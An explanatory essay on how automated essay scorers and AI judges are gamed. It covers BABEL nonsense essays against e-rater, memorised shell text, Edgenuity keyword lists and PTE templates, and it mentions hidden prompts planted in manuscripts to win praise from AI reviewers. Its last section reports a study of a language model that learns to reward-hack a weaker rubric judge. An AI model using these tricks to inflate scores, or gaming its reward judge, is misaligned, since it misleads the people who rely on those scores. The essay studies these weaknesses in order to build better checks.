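A trick essay's features can also lie outside the range found in the training essays. *Improving performance of automated scoring*, a 2013 conference paper, warns that a scoring model can become unstable on such essays. If the training essays have between zero and eight cue phrases, for example, regression fits a weight that works within that range, and the program then applies the same weight to an essay with thirty. The paper proposes measuring the confidence of each score and passing doubtful essays to a person.

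Adding a few trick essays to the agreement study wouldn't help much either. Suppose a program comes within a point of the human score on 93% of sincere essays and on no trick essays. If one essay in 200 is a trick, overall agreement falls only to 0.995 × 93%, or about 92.5%. That drop is too small to notice, even though the program fails on every trick essay, so the study would need to report the results for trick essays separately.

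### Challenging an AI judge

Newer scorers may also agree with human raters without being robust. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, note that automated systems often match or beat trained human raters but have still proved vulnerable to irrelevant features and deliberate tricks. Their study examines this problem in scorers built on language models.

A developer could run the 2001 challenge on an AI judge with few changes. For the question about the feverish baby, writers would read the judge's instructions and rubric, then write some dangerous answers that they expected the judge to score high and some excellent ones that they expected it to score low. Doctors who didn't know which answers were meant to be dangerous would then score them all, and their scores would be the standard for checking the judge's.

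The excellent answers matter as much as the dangerous ones, because a low score for an excellent answer may show that the rubric gives no credit for good work its author didn't expect. The checklists on which experienced doctors lost marks had the same problem.

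## BABEL, the generator of nonsense essays

Supporters of essay-scoring software used to argue that an expert writer might trick a program but a student couldn't. Perelman, in *BABEL Generator*, recalls deciding to test this with "something less intelligent than any student, another computer". In 2014 he and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel and Damien Jiang of MIT and Milo Beckman of Harvard, wrote the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. It took them four weekly meetings. The user types in one to three keywords and gets back about 500 words of fluent gibberish. This sentence comes from an essay about a theatre that e-rater gave its top score:

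> Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration.

The team tried BABEL on the four scoring programs they could access, and all four gave its essays high scores. Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper* reports that one essay got 5.4 out of 6 from MY Access!, a writing tutor that uses the same scoring technology as a business-school admissions test. The team has not tested a fifth program, from Pearson, because the company refused access. Perelman says a Pearson executive objected to his wanting "to show why it doesn't work".

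The designers of BABEL have not described in detail how it works. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, note that it builds on the Dada Engine, which produces random text from a grammar, a set of sentence patterns with slots to fill. One pattern recurs in the published essays: the keyword is the most fundamental X of Y, where X is a rare noun and Y is a synonym for humankind. Other patterns supply linking phrases, a rhetorical question with its answer, or an example from the writer's philosophy class.

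### What e-rater version 2 adds up

Perelman's team based BABEL largely on Attali and Burstein's published description of e-rater version 2, which lists ten features. The steps in that description therefore explain most of BABEL's success.

Four of them are error rates, for grammar, usage, mechanics and style. To find grammatical errors, the program looks for pairs of neighbouring words that appear far less often in edited English than expected. It adds one to each error count, divides by the number of words and takes the logarithm. Adding one avoids the logarithm of zero, but it also favours long essays. A faultless essay has an adjusted rate of 1/500 if it is 500 words long, but only 1/1,000 if it is 1,000 words long.

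BABEL's sentences contain mistakes, especially with articles and prepositions, but e-rater missed many of them. Perelman cites research in which Criterion, ETS's classroom version of e-rater, detected only about 40% of article errors and 25% of preposition errors.

Two more features measure organisation and development. ETS trained the software on essays that people had annotated, so that it could label stretches of text as introduction, thesis, main point, supporting idea or conclusion. In the 2006 version, the organisation feature compares these elements with those of a minimal five-paragraph essay, and a fourth main point doesn't raise the feature's value. The development feature is the average length of the elements.

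Perelman describes a simpler calculation, which also draws on later ETS papers, in which organisation is the number of elements. Together, the two features then come close to measuring length, because the number of elements times their average length is the number of words. If an essay has $L$ words and $n$ elements, and the program takes logarithms of both features,

$$\ln n + \ln\frac{L}{n} = \ln L$$

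With equal weights, the program would in effect be rewarding word count through two separate measures. Perelman oversimplifies by equating elements with paragraphs, since a paragraph in Attali and Burstein's annotated example can contain three elements, but this doesn't change the arithmetic.

The last four features concern words. One measures how rare the words are and another how long they are, and BABEL does extremely well on both. The other two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of graded essays on the same question. These two accounted for only about 15% of the total weight on average, and they don't appear in Cahill and colleagues' list of the 2014 engine's scoring features.

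E-rater then standardises each feature, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, and takes a weighted average of the features. The weights can come from linear regression on human scores or from expert judgement. Organisation and development generally have the largest weights. E-rater then rescales the results so that their average and spread match those of human scores.

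The table shows how a nonsense essay can score highly in such a sum. Positive values are better than average. The numbers are invented, except the 15% for question vocabulary.

| Group of features | Weight | Nonsense essay | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation and development | 0.45 | +1 | +0.45 |
| Freedom from errors | 0.25 | +1 | +0.25 |
| Rare and long words | 0.15 | +3 | +0.45 |
| Vocabulary suited to the question | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 |
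| Weighted average | | | +1.00 |

If an average essay gets 3.5 and each unit of the weighted average is worth 1.5 points, this essay, with a weighted average of 1, gets a 5. Suppose the developers add a feature for meaning, on which the essay is three standard deviations below average, and give it 10% of the weight. The weighted average falls to 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the score falls to 4.4. The developers would have to give meaning a quarter of the weight to bring the essay down to an average score, and two-thirds to bring it down to a 1.

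### Sixteen top scores

For the main trial, Perelman paid to use Score It Now, a website where people can practise the two GRE essays and have e-rater score them. The site accepted up to 1,000 words. To make longer essays, the team generated two from the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together.

Sixteen of the 38 scored essays got a 6, and 14 of those had between 950 and 999 words. Perelman's page gives the length and score of every essay, so we can also count those with lower scores.

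| Length in words | Score of 4 | Score of 5 | Score of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 550 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 550 to 949 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| 950 to 999 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

It is hard to tell whether longer student essays score higher because their writers had more to say. BABEL's essays are nonsense at any length, so the rise in score from 4 to 6 can't reflect better arguments. A third of the longest ones got only a 5, so word count wasn't the only influence.

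The only essay to get a 0 had 1,071 words. The site gave being off topic as one reason, but also warned that the essay was too long to score accurately. Other essays received the comment that the writer "articulates a clear and insightful position on the issue". That is probably standard text for a high score, but a student who paid for practice would have taken it as feedback.

### The ETS detector

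ETS repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. Cahill and colleagues generated at least 1,000 BABEL essays for each of 100 questions from three high-stakes tests. They give the total as 106,239, although the figures in their table add up to 109,211. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of the essays a 4 or a 5 and flagged none of them.

A 2016 version added features, including one for coherence and one for overall grammaticality. It gave many more 3s on three of the five tasks, but scores changed little on a fourth and not at all on the fifth, in which candidates summarise and compare two sources. Cahill and colleagues say the scores were still much too high. Adding measures of qualities that BABEL essays lack helped only a little, as one would expect when the score is a weighted sum.

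They then trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees that vote, to recognise BABEL essays from e-rater's own features. For comparison they chose sincere essays with similar e-rater scores, so the classifier couldn't succeed just by separating high scores from low ones. It made no mistakes on 41,260 essays that it had not seen in training.

The same features could identify the nonsense perfectly and also give it a 5, depending on how the program used them. On all five tasks, the vocabulary values for BABEL essays and sincere essays didn't overlap, because no student used such rare words so consistently. A linear regression scores rarer words as better, however extreme they get, whereas a decision tree can learn that beyond a certain point they are a sign of BABEL.

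To check for false alarms, the researchers ran the classifier on 434,656 real test essays. The abstract reports 76 flags, but that is the count for just one of the five tasks, and the paper's table adds up to 90. The abstract also says human raters had given every flagged essay either a 1 or no valid score, but the table includes one that got a 2. Neither discrepancy matters much in practice, since 90 flags is only about one essay in 4,800.

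The perfect result is weaker evidence about detecting nonsense in general. The same generator produced all the nonsense in the training and test sets, so the classifier could have learned patterns specific to that generator.

Cahill and colleagues therefore also tried a more general measure of how closely an essay's words are related to one another. Software represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, derived from the contexts in which it appears in news articles, so that related words have similar lists. The researchers averaged the similarity of every pair of content words in an essay. BABEL essays averaged about 0.09 on all five tasks. Sincere essays averaged between 0.11 and 0.14 on four of the tasks, and their scores overlapped little with those of BABEL essays. On the source-comparison task, sincere essays averaged only 0.10, and the overlap was considerable.

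This measure would catch the sentence about gravity even if BABEL had used common words, because brains, pendulums and pay have little to do with one another. But the average doesn't depend on word order, so scrambling the words of a good essay about libraries would leave it unchanged.

### Whether the detector answers the objection

In 2020 Perelman replied that the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist, because BABEL was a research tool that nobody could run in an examination hall. It was meant to expose a fault in the scoring, which the new e-rater still had. By his reading of ETS's charts, about three-quarters of the BABEL essays for what he took to be a teachers' test still got a 5, as did nearly all of those for the source-comparison task. ETS had used BABEL's standard length of about 500 words, and the essays would probably have scored even higher at twice that length.

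Cahill and colleagues at ETS had already made much the same observation, writing that no student is likely to produce such incoherent text in a test. They add that in high-stakes tests such as the GRE, an essay goes to expert human raters if e-rater's score is far from the first human score, and ETS typically discards the machine's score. Because candidates won't hand in BABEL essays, ETS sees little reason to worry about them, and Perelman sees little reason to be impressed by a detector that catches them.

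The disagreement is about how well a diluted version of BABEL's nonsense would work. Perelman thinks students can learn to pad their essays and memorise long, rare words, and that the detector almost certainly won't flag it. Cahill and colleagues doubt that a little nonsense would be as effective. They point out that when Bejar and colleagues substituted rarer synonyms in essays, 80% to 90% of e-rater's scores didn't change. They also concede that essays with some nonsense among reasonable text would be harder to detect than pure BABEL.

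Human review also offers less protection against an ordinary essay with a few long words added than against complete nonsense. By 2020, according to an ETS web page that Perelman quotes, the GRE averaged the human and e-rater scores when they closely agreed. If a person gave an essay a 1 and e-rater gave it a 5, a second person would score it. If some well-chosen long words raised only e-rater's score, from 3 to 4, the gap might be too small to trigger a second human score, and the candidate would gain half a point.

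One of the flagged essays suggests that real candidates sometimes write a little like BABEL. It refers to the "perusing" section where one would expect "reading", and says that flatworms have no "characteristic predators", presumably meaning natural ones. The writer may have swapped in synonyms without knowing how to use them. The human raters weren't impressed by such essays, so this is not evidence that the strategy works.

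Researchers could settle much of this by replacing 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of the sentences in sincere essays with BABEL's, then comparing e-rater's scores, human scores and the detector's flags. Perelman would be right to worry if, at some level, e-rater's score rose while the human score fell and the detector did not flag the essays. If the scores diverged this way only at levels the detector catches, ETS would have the better argument.

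### Nonsense in front of a language model

Programs that learn their features from text don't necessarily do better. *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning* (2019) found that a neural scorer and a feature-based one were both weak on essays with shuffled sentences. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, tested DeBERTa, a fairly small language model that they had trained to predict essay scores. The repetition trick of 2001 still worked on this scorer, despite its completely different design. Pasting in a second copy of the essay raised its scores by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale, according to Walsh and Ivan.

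It didn't work on the system that Walsh and Ivan tested themselves. Their system uses GPT-5-series models to judge whether an answer shows particular behaviours, such as managing a disagreement, and a regression to turn those judgements into a score from 1 to 5. The test asks students how they would handle a difficult situation, so spelling and style aren't supposed to count. They altered 545 answers, averaging 54 words each, and scored them again.

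| Change to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| A second copy of the answer added | 2.82 |
| A restatement of the scenario added | 3.12 |
| A stock sentence about being respectful added | 3.28 |
| Each character altered with a 30% chance | 2.98 |
| Each character altered with a 50% chance | 1.70 |
| Moved to another question about the same skill | 2.38 |
| Moved to a question about a different skill | 1.69 |

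Restating the scenario made the answers 77% longer but didn't raise their scores, so this system doesn't seem to reward length as older ones did. It was less strict about relevance. The average score of 3.11 is 2.11 points above the scale's minimum of 1. Answers to the wrong question about the same skill kept 1.38 of those points, or about 65%, and only 13% of them got the lowest score.

That reading may be too harsh. Good general advice on collaboration might fit a second question about collaboration, and no human scored the mismatched answers to establish what they deserved. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test, and they studied only one system. They do acknowledge that some off-topic answers score above the minimum, and they suggest flagging such answers separately.

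Other automated graders have been similarly lenient. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) describes a competition in which automated systems rated answers to questions about study material. The organisers included some answers that fitted the material but not the question, and others with their words in random order. Most systems gave the off-question answers lower ratings, but not close to the 0 that the organisers thought was right. Ratings for the scrambled answers also fell, but not close to 0. A little credit for a scrambled answer might be fair, since a reader can sometimes work out a short factual answer from its words, but credit for answering a different question is harder to defend.

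Keyword stuffing exploits the same leniency. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) had language models judge whether passages were relevant to a search query. The researchers inserted the query, or its separate words, into irrelevant passages and strings of random words. The correct label was always 0, but the models sometimes judged the passages relevant. Matching words are a more reasonable clue in search than in grading, though. Some of the models, such as GPT-4, are also now old.

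How much keywords help may depend on the question. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) created fake answers to medical questions by drawing random words from the description of the patient. To the software, the fakes were very similar to correct answers on one question but clearly different on another. Three fakes exactly matched real correct answers. When the patient description contains the words of the answer, a candidate can sometimes be right by copying them, and no grader could tell from the text alone whether the candidate knew the answer.

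Models may also misjudge the two qualities that BABEL lacks, coherence and relevance, when they score sincere essays. Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, had five models score 67 Italian psychology essays on four criteria. The models tended to score coherence too high, and they barely agreed with one another about pertinence. However, if nearly all the students stayed on topic, the essays would have differed little in pertinence, which could explain the low agreement.

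### Meaning that the reader supplies

A language model can often detect that BABEL's prose is wrong. In *ChatGPT vs. BABEL*, a post on the blog curmudgucation, the blogger gave the free version of ChatGPT several passages that BABEL had produced from the words "isolationism", "Europe" and "war". ChatGPT described the worst of them as "semantically unstable" and pointed out that the brain doesn't receive neutrinos for irascibility. But it also praised an earlier passage for its "strong philosophical ambition", and when asked for rewrites, it turned the gibberish into plausible sentences about war and human nature. The post is an anecdote and reports no scores, so it doesn't show what grade BABEL would have received.

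AI judges may carry a risk that e-rater didn't. Walsh and Ivan's system gave almost the same scores when nearly a third of the characters were wrong, presumably because the models could work out what the student had meant. That ability is useful when a student has a point to make, but with a BABEL essay it could lead a judge to invent an argument and credit the writer for it. A developer could check for this by asking the judge to quote the exact words that meet each criterion, then seeing whether those words make the point on their own.

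The clearest recent case of a model rewarding nonsense comes from literary writing. AFP's *ChatGPT gives high rank to meaningless sentences, sparking academic concern* (2026) reports that Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich asked OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to rate short texts out of 10 for literary quality. He began with three plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain, then wrote increasingly strange versions using words from categories such as technical jargon, film noir and the human body. The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features switched on. Adding nonsense to an argument could also make the model judge the argument more or less favorably.

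The research had not yet gone through peer review, and literary quality is an unusually loose criterion. Some admired poems would look like nonsense in a GRE essay. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who wasn't involved, told AFP that humans may not be so different. Testing that would require people to rate the same texts without knowing how Heilig had made them. The effect on arguments is more worrying for AI judges, because the added words should not have affected the scores there.

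Heilig had published a similar experiment the previous August. He told AFP that GPT later began calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", which made him suspect that OpenAI had trained it to recognise them. If so, a judge could pass a test built from the published phrases and still rate new nonsense highly, so anyone who repeats the experiment should write new phrases.

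## Memorised passages and keyword lists in real tests

Candidates can memorise paragraphs before a test, even though they can't run BABEL during it. The best-known sign that this affects a scoring program came from a check on whether e-rater treated different groups of candidates alike.

### Higher machine scores for mainland China

Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, compared human and e-rater scores on GRE essays by gender, ethnicity and country. The two averages were close for most groups. But on issue essays from mainland China, e-rater averaged 3.74 and human readers 3.29, according to the researchers' summary in Wendler and Bridgeman. ETS put the gap at up to 0.60 standard deviations, six times the difference at which it flags a group for attention.

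Bridgeman and colleagues suspected that coaching schools caused the gap between e-rater and human scores in mainland China, where the schools encourage candidates to memorise large chunks of generic, grammatical text. A human reader who notices that such a passage is slightly off the topic will give it a low score, while e-rater rewards its grammar and structure. They thought language was an unlikely cause because the gap was much smaller in Taiwan, which shares a language with the mainland. They also noted that the mainland gap was smaller on argument essays, where prepared text should be harder to use because the candidate has to find the flaws in a particular argument.

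ETS found the same gap in issue essays from 2009 and 2010, using newly built scoring models.

| Candidates | Human average | E-rater average | E-rater minus human, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
| India | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| Korea | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.02 |
| Taiwan | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| African American | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |

None of this shows that memorised text caused the gap. ETS grouped the overseas candidates by where they took the test. It didn't know who had attended a coaching school or which sentences they had memorised, and Taiwan differs from the mainland in many ways besides coaching.

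Another possible cause lies in the essays. Candidates from mainland China wrote longer issue essays than candidates overall, with more sophisticated vocabulary and higher organisation scores but also more language errors. In e-rater's weighted sum, length and vocabulary can make up for errors. Human readers seemed to apply conditional rules instead, perhaps refusing a 4 to any essay whose errors obscure its meaning. A candidate who wrote a long, error-filled essay from scratch would therefore also score higher with e-rater than with human readers.

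In a follow-up, *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018), experts reread essays on which people and e-rater disagreed most. They found that "shell text", meaning reusable sentences that fit almost any subject, was common in the mainland essays, particularly the argument ones (quoted in *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, a post on TOEFL Resources, a website for teachers of the test). The gap is smaller on argument essays, so if shells are more common there, they can't be the whole explanation. But the experts saw only the essays with the largest disagreements, so the pattern may not hold for the rest.

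Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013), in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, ran a shell detector over more than 200,000 GRE essays and had a selection of them rescored. They found no evidence that shell language had affected candidates' scores. ETS trains GRE readers to treat shell text neutrally and look for ideas beyond it, so the result may mean the training works. It doesn't show whether e-rater's scores rise with the amount of shell text. Researchers could use the detector to test whether the gap between e-rater and human scores grows with the share of shell text, both in mainland essays and in all others.

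### Lower machine scores for African American candidates

On argument essays, African American men and women averaged about 3.3 from human readers and 3.1 from e-rater, a gap of at most 0.18 standard deviations. E-rater scored candidates from mainland China higher than human readers did, and by a much larger margin. In the 2009–10 argument essays, African American candidates had a slightly higher average than candidates from mainland China when scored by human readers, but a lower average when scored by e-rater.

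Nothing suggests that these candidates were gaming the test. A measurable stand-in for quality can also miss good work that lacks the measured features. Someone who exposes the flaw in an argument in three plain paragraphs may impress a human reader but get a mediocre score from a program that gives weight to length and rare words. This explanation is a guess, though the experts did think that e-rater overvalued length and occasionally undervalued content. Ramineni and Williamson also considered whether the human scores were at fault.

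Detecting memorised text would do nothing for candidates whom the program underrates.

### What a higher machine score was worth

These gaps were one reason ETS used e-rater only as a check on GRE readers. When the human and machine scores differed by more than half a point, ETS brought in a second reader and averaged the two human scores. ETS found no group differences of concern under this rule.

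An inflated machine score could still be worth a little. Suppose an essay deserves a 3, and readers give it a 2, a 3 or a 4 with chances of 25%, 50% and 25%. If e-rater gives it a 4, a generous first reader's 4 stands, but a 3 or a 2 brings in a second reader, whose score averages 3. The expected result is

$$0.25 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 3 + 0.25 \times 2.5 = 3.125$$

If e-rater gives it a 2, the same calculation produces 2.875, so the check reduces a two-point difference between machine scores to a quarter of a point.

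In the TOEFL, ETS averaged the human and machine scores, so an inflated machine score mattered more. ETS called in another reader only when the two scores differed by at least 1.5 on a five-point scale. TOEFL Resources' *A few more e-rater notes* estimates that memorised text in one of the two writing tasks could add up to 2.25 points on the 30-point writing scale without an extra reading. An e-rater score nearly 1.5 too high would add about 0.75 to the essay's score and about 0.375 to the average of the two tasks, which is about 2.25 points out of 30. Few candidates can have gained that much, since the average gap for mainland Chinese candidates on the TOEFL was only 0.25 standard deviations.

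The same post explains how a teacher prepares students for this. They memorise an opening such as "To begin with, ___ can improve our overall physical condition", and a sentence about the importance of health to follow it. Five or six openings, on topics such as careers and creativity, cover most questions. If a student uses this method in both body paragraphs, 15% to 20% of the essay will be in perfect English. For the library question, the opening would become "Sunday opening can improve our overall physical condition", which is grammatical but not very convincing.

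### Keyword lists on Edgenuity

In 2020 a 12-year-old and his mother found a trick that required no coaching. Slashdot's *These Students Figured Out Their Tests Were Graded by AI* reproduces part of Monica Chin's original report in The Verge. Lazare Simmons got 50 out of 100 for his first short-answer history homework on Edgenuity, an online learning platform, and the grade arrived within seconds. His mother, Dana Simmons, a history professor, guessed that the software was looking for keywords.

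Lazare began answering each question with two long sentences and a list of possibly relevant words. For a question about how Constantinople's location helped the Byzantine empire, he included "wealth", "caravan", "ship", "India", "China" and "Middle East". According to his mother, he then got 100% on every assignment. Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* adds that other students got perfect scores by copying the question into the answer box.

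The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm* quotes the scoring rule from Edgenuity's website. In activities that used keywords for scoring, an answer with none of the keywords got 0% and an answer with at least one got 100%.

A list works under this rule because the student doesn't need to know which word counts. If each plausible word has a one in five chance of being a keyword, a single word succeeds 20% of the time. Ten such words, if their chances are independent, succeed

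$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

of the time.

The rule doesn't explain Lazare's original 50, since no single answer could score that. Perhaps the homework had two questions and only one of his answers contained a keyword. The rule rewarded lists of keywords, but it would have given nothing to a pupil who explained the trade routes correctly without using any of them.

Edgenuity didn't respond to The Verge's repeated requests for comment, but later said that its algorithms were not meant to "supplant" grading by teachers (quoted in Curmudgucation, 2020). Teachers could override the grades, but most of the students in The Verge's report, which Low (2020) reposted, had never seen a teacher do so. More than 20,000 American schools used the platform, although short answers were only a small part of the work. The press accounts rely on a handful of students, so they can't show how many others used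 keyword lists.

Lazare and his mother got an immediate score for every attempt, which was more useful than the technical description of e-rater that the writers in the 2001 challenge had.

### Templates in the Pearson Test of English

Candidates who get one score, weeks after a test, can't experiment like that alone, but coaches and websites can pool many candidates' reports. There is a large online market in templates for the Pearson Test of English (PTE), whose scores can affect university places, jobs and residency. These templates are memorised essays with gaps to fill. One includes the line "___ can not only contribute to ___, but also lead to numerous other benefits".

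*Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes Pearson's program for finding such essays. The program compares each essay with a list of known templates and with the question, allowing for small changes of wording, and measures how much text matches neither. A random forest, the same kind of classifier ETS used against BABEL, then labels the essay as heavily templated or not.

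Experts labelled 319 essays as having little or no templating, some, or a lot. The researchers trained the program on 213 of them and tested it on the other 106. It found 32 of the 55 heavily templated essays in the test set and wrongly flagged none of the other 51. That is encouraging, but with only 51 essays, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. Pearson therefore has people check a sample of flagged essays before it puts a version of the program into use.

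Experts don't always agree about what counts as a template. Pearson no longer had the agreement figures for the 319 essays, so Samant and colleagues reported them for a separate task, in which two readers decided whether each of 4,000 essays showed any templating. They agreed on 77.25%. But both readers said yes about 71% of the time, so they would have agreed on 58.97% by chance. Cohen's kappa is therefore

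$$\kappa = \frac{0.7725-0.5897}{1-0.5897} \approx 0.446$$

Of the 1,141 essays in which the first reader saw no templating, the second saw it in 443.

Some of this disagreement comes from what readers remember. A reader who meets a template for the first time often assumes the wording is the candidate's own, and recognises the template only after seeing nearly identical wording several times. Candidates whose essays are read early may therefore escape detection when later ones using the same template are caught.

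After Pearson released the program, its detection rate fell steadily. The researchers looked at recent essays and social media and found that candidates had switched to new templates rather than given them up. Each update to the program raised the detection rate until candidates heard that the "algorithm" had changed. Pearson hasn't published the percentages, so outsiders can't judge how large these changes were. Pearson (2025) announced that human experts would work alongside AI to detect copied or unoriginal responses.

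Online videos for candidates also increasingly warned that a template alone wouldn't earn a high score, and advised them to address the question and fill the template's gaps with correct English. If candidates follow that advice, the detector will have improved how they prepare as well as catching some of them.

### Where taught structure ends

Schools also teach pupils to state a position, deal with an objection and finish with a conclusion. Samant and colleagues cite a definition of gaming as irrelevant strategies that "misrepresent or obscure a test taker's true ability". By that definition, the same memorised sentence can be gaming in one test and harmless in another. The PTE score is supposed to measure whether a candidate can construct English sentences, so a memorised sentence misrepresents that ability. In a test of reasoning, a memorised opening obscures very little of the candidate's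 ability if the reasons that follow are their own.

Suppose a teacher gives the class the frame "Some people say ___, but ___" for the library question. One pupil writes, "Some people say it would cost too much, but volunteers could run the desk." Another writes, "Some people say it would cost too much, but the benefits are too great to ignore." Only the first has answered the objection. The second reply would fit any proposal, yet a hurried rater might give both pupils 2 points for dealing with the other side.

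Penalising the frame would hurt the first pupil as well, and the frame isn't the problem here. ETS's neutral approach to shell text seems better, because readers can give credit for the reply about volunteers without deciding whether the pupil memorised the rest. Some of the GRE experts thought candidates used shells cleverly to improve an essay's structure without making it less original. But neutrality is harder to apply to organisation, because if a rubric gives points for a clear structure, someone has to decide whether a memorised structure deserves them.

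### Tests that language models grade

Well-documented cases of candidates gaming a language model in a real examination are hard to find, perhaps because few important tests rely on one alone, or because candidates who succeed don't publicise it. The nearest case is in academic publishing. According to Cursor's *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, some researchers hid instructions in their manuscripts asking AI reviewers for praise.

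24 Канал's *ШІ не здатен адекватно оцінювати тексти, написані людиною* reports a Cambridge-led trial with 761 psychology essays in which language models gave more credit than human markers for length, wide vocabulary and complex sentences. PTE templates supply all three, so coaches may be able to exploit this difference. The trial didn't involve deliberate gaming, so it doesn't show whether a template would raise a score.

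Coaches could use practice services to learn which changes raise a score. TOEFL Resources reports that ETS licensed e-rater to KMF, a Chinese test-preparation site, where students could revise an essay and see how its score changed. A testing company that lets candidates practise with the AI judge used in its exam would give them the same opportunity.

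## Language models trained to satisfy a rubric

Rubric-based training gives a language model far more attempts at raising its score than any student gets on a practice site. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 12,500 medical questions. The model went through the questions five times and wrote 16 answers to each one every time, so an AI judge scored about a million answers. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, wanted to know how much of the rise in score came from better answers and how much from gaming, which machine-learning researchers call reward hacking.

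Rubric-based rewards have probably already shaped widely used models. Shan and Shao cite technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though these only partly document the practice.

### How the reward adds up

Each question has its own rubric. The reward is a weighted sum like the one Gunjal and colleagues used, with a second term for faults:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

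Here $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that criterion $k$ holds and 0 if not. The weight $w_k$ is positive for something the answer should do and negative for a fault. The second sum gives points for each fault the answer avoids.

Suppose the rubric for the question about the feverish six-week-old gives 2 points for each of four required pieces of advice: have the baby seen now, give no medicine first, watch for warning signs and keep feeding. It subtracts 1 point for a false claim. A short, correct answer includes the first two pieces of advice. A long answer includes all four but falsely adds that fever at this age usually comes from teething.

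| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Required points, out of 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Avoiding a false claim, out of 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | 5/9 ≈ 0.56 | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 |

The short answer would outscore the long one only if the penalty were more than 4, which is over twice the value of a required point. The penalty also applies only once, so a long answer with ten false claims would still get 8/9.

The rubrics in the experiments gave points for avoiding faults, with criteria such as containing no medically incorrect statements. The arithmetic is the same as with negative weights, which the rubrics did not use.

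The training algorithm reinforces answers whose rewards are above the average for the same question. If these two were the only answers, the average reward would be about 0.72, and training would push the model towards the long answer, including the remark about teething.

### Judges inside and outside the training

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model, in four runs, two on medical questions and two on scientific ones. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge (the AI judge that supplies the reward) and the other used GPT-OSS-120B. All other training settings were the same.

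Three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, acted as reference judges. They applied the same rubrics to the trained model's answers but had no influence on the training. On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 83% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes a similar comparison, using one stronger judge from another model family.

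When GPT-4o-mini was the judge for medical training, the scores it gave kept rising almost to the end. The reference judges' scores rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. So the model did improve at first, but the training judge's scores didn't show when it stopped improving.

### The exploitation rate

To measure the training judge's mistakes, the researchers checked the model's answers every 25 training steps for criteria that the judge now credited but hadn't at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three reference judges rejected. If the training judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the reference judges unanimously reject four of them, the rate is 40%.

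| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

A judge with 83% agreement could be wrong about so many of its credits because most answers met only a minority of the criteria. In the initial medical test, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed about 10 criteria in every 100 and wrongly failed about 7. If the answers met 25 of every 100 criteria, it would credit 18 correctly and 10 incorrectly, so 36% of its credits would be wrong before training began.

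The rate can rise because wrong credits become more common or because right ones become rarer. Once the model stops improving, few new credits can be deserved. Many of the new credits still given may come from borderline criteria that the judge credits at one check, rejects at the next and then credits again. Some of the rise to 65% may therefore reflect stalled learning rather than a model getting better at misleading the judge, though in either case the later training mostly rewarded the wrong things.

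Larger models showed the same pattern. For versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the medical exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, though the larger models earned higher scores from the reference judges.

HealthBench provided a separate check because its physician-written rubrics were not used in training. The model scored 0.214 before training. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, its score peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277. With GPT-OSS-120B, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. Even with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, the model finished well above where it started. But HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, so it may miss some of the same problems as the training rubrics.

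The flatter rates under GPT-OSS-120B are less informative if the reference judges are no more accurate than it is. Mahmoud and colleagues tested all the judges against pass-or-fail labels from medical experts, using macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally. The three reference judges scored between 79.7 and 80.9 out of 100, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. GPT-OSS-120B was as good as the reference judges on this test, so some of the 15% to 21% may be cases in which it was right and they were wrong.

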